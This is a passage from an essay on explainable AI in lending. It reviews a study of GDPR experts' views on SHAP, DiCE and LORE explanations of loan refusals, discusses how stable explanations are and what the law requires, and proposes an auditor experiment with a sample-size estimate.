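The interviews so far were with people who build or analyse models, but a lender also has to satisfy lawyers and refused applicants. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) studied what experts on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, expect from an explanation. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews.

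The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser. A random forest had refused a customer's loan application, correctly in one case and by mistake in the other. Each expert saw a SHAP plot for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP plot, counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of decision rules from LORE.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The plot for the whole model did worst because it contained nothing about the customer. Several experts wanted plain text alongside the plots, and some wanted the bank's justification as well as the features. Above all, they judged an explanation by whether the customer could use it to check and contest the decision. A small majority thought the DiCE counterfactuals would let the customer contest it, and opinion on the SHAP plot for the single decision was evenly split. But the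 experts generally considered both inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. Their views were similar whether or not the refusal was correct.

DiCE is useful for contesting a decision, but less suited to people who also want stability. In repeated runs by Conti and colleagues, DiCE was generally less stable than LIME. A customer asking how to qualify for a loan might get advice that another run would not have produced.

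State and colleagues identified reverse engineering, in which someone reconstructs the bank's model from its explanations, as the main technical risk. They mention stability only in their own recommendations, as part of giving people reliable information. The experts did not raise it, but they never saw two runs of the same explanation, so this is little evidence of whether they would accept reasons that change. Only four experts assessed LORE and six assessed DiCE, so the comparisons between methods are rough.

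The law leaves a lot open. As State and colleagues summarise it, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them, for instance because a contract requires them, the person affected can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, and legal scholars dispute its force. Article 12 requires clear and accessible information. Under official guidance, a lender that relies on a credit score must be able to explain the score and its rationale to the applicant.

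None of the safeguards that State and colleagues list concerns whether a second run would return the same explanation. They describe the right to an explanation as a general standard, because neither the regulation nor the guidance specifies the explanation's content or form. The strongest legal case for repeatable explanations is therefore probably the right to contest a decision. If a bank attributes a refusal to an applicant's debt, she challenges it, and a rerun attributes it to her income, she can reasonably ask which reason was true. Storing the seed would only let the bank reproduce the first explanation, so it would also need enough samples for the main reasons to stay the same under other seeds.

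Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) adds a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. State and colleagues left the act out because it was still a draft when they designed their study, so their experts' views apply only to the GDPR.

### Measuring decisions instead of preferences

Boggust and colleagues report that participants with the cards could pick a suitable method in a few minutes, where "suitable" means that it matched the attributes they had just ranked. Neither this study nor those by Krishna and colleagues and by State and colleagues tested whether people made better decisions with a method that matched their needs. State and colleagues cite a survey that found user tests for only about one in five explanation methods.

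Such a test could use the scanned documents from the settings experiments, since some classifiers of these documents rely on identification codes printed on the page. Researchers could randomly assign auditors either the most popular explanation method or one chosen with a saliency card, and count how many notice that the classifier relies on the codes. Some auditors should get a classifier that doesn't use the codes, because otherwise a method that made everyone suspicious would score best.

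If 50% of auditors found the shortcut with the popular method and 70% with the matched one, the study would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The two groups together would have about 20 times as many people as Boggust and colleagues interviewed, not counting the auditors who get the classifier without the shortcut.
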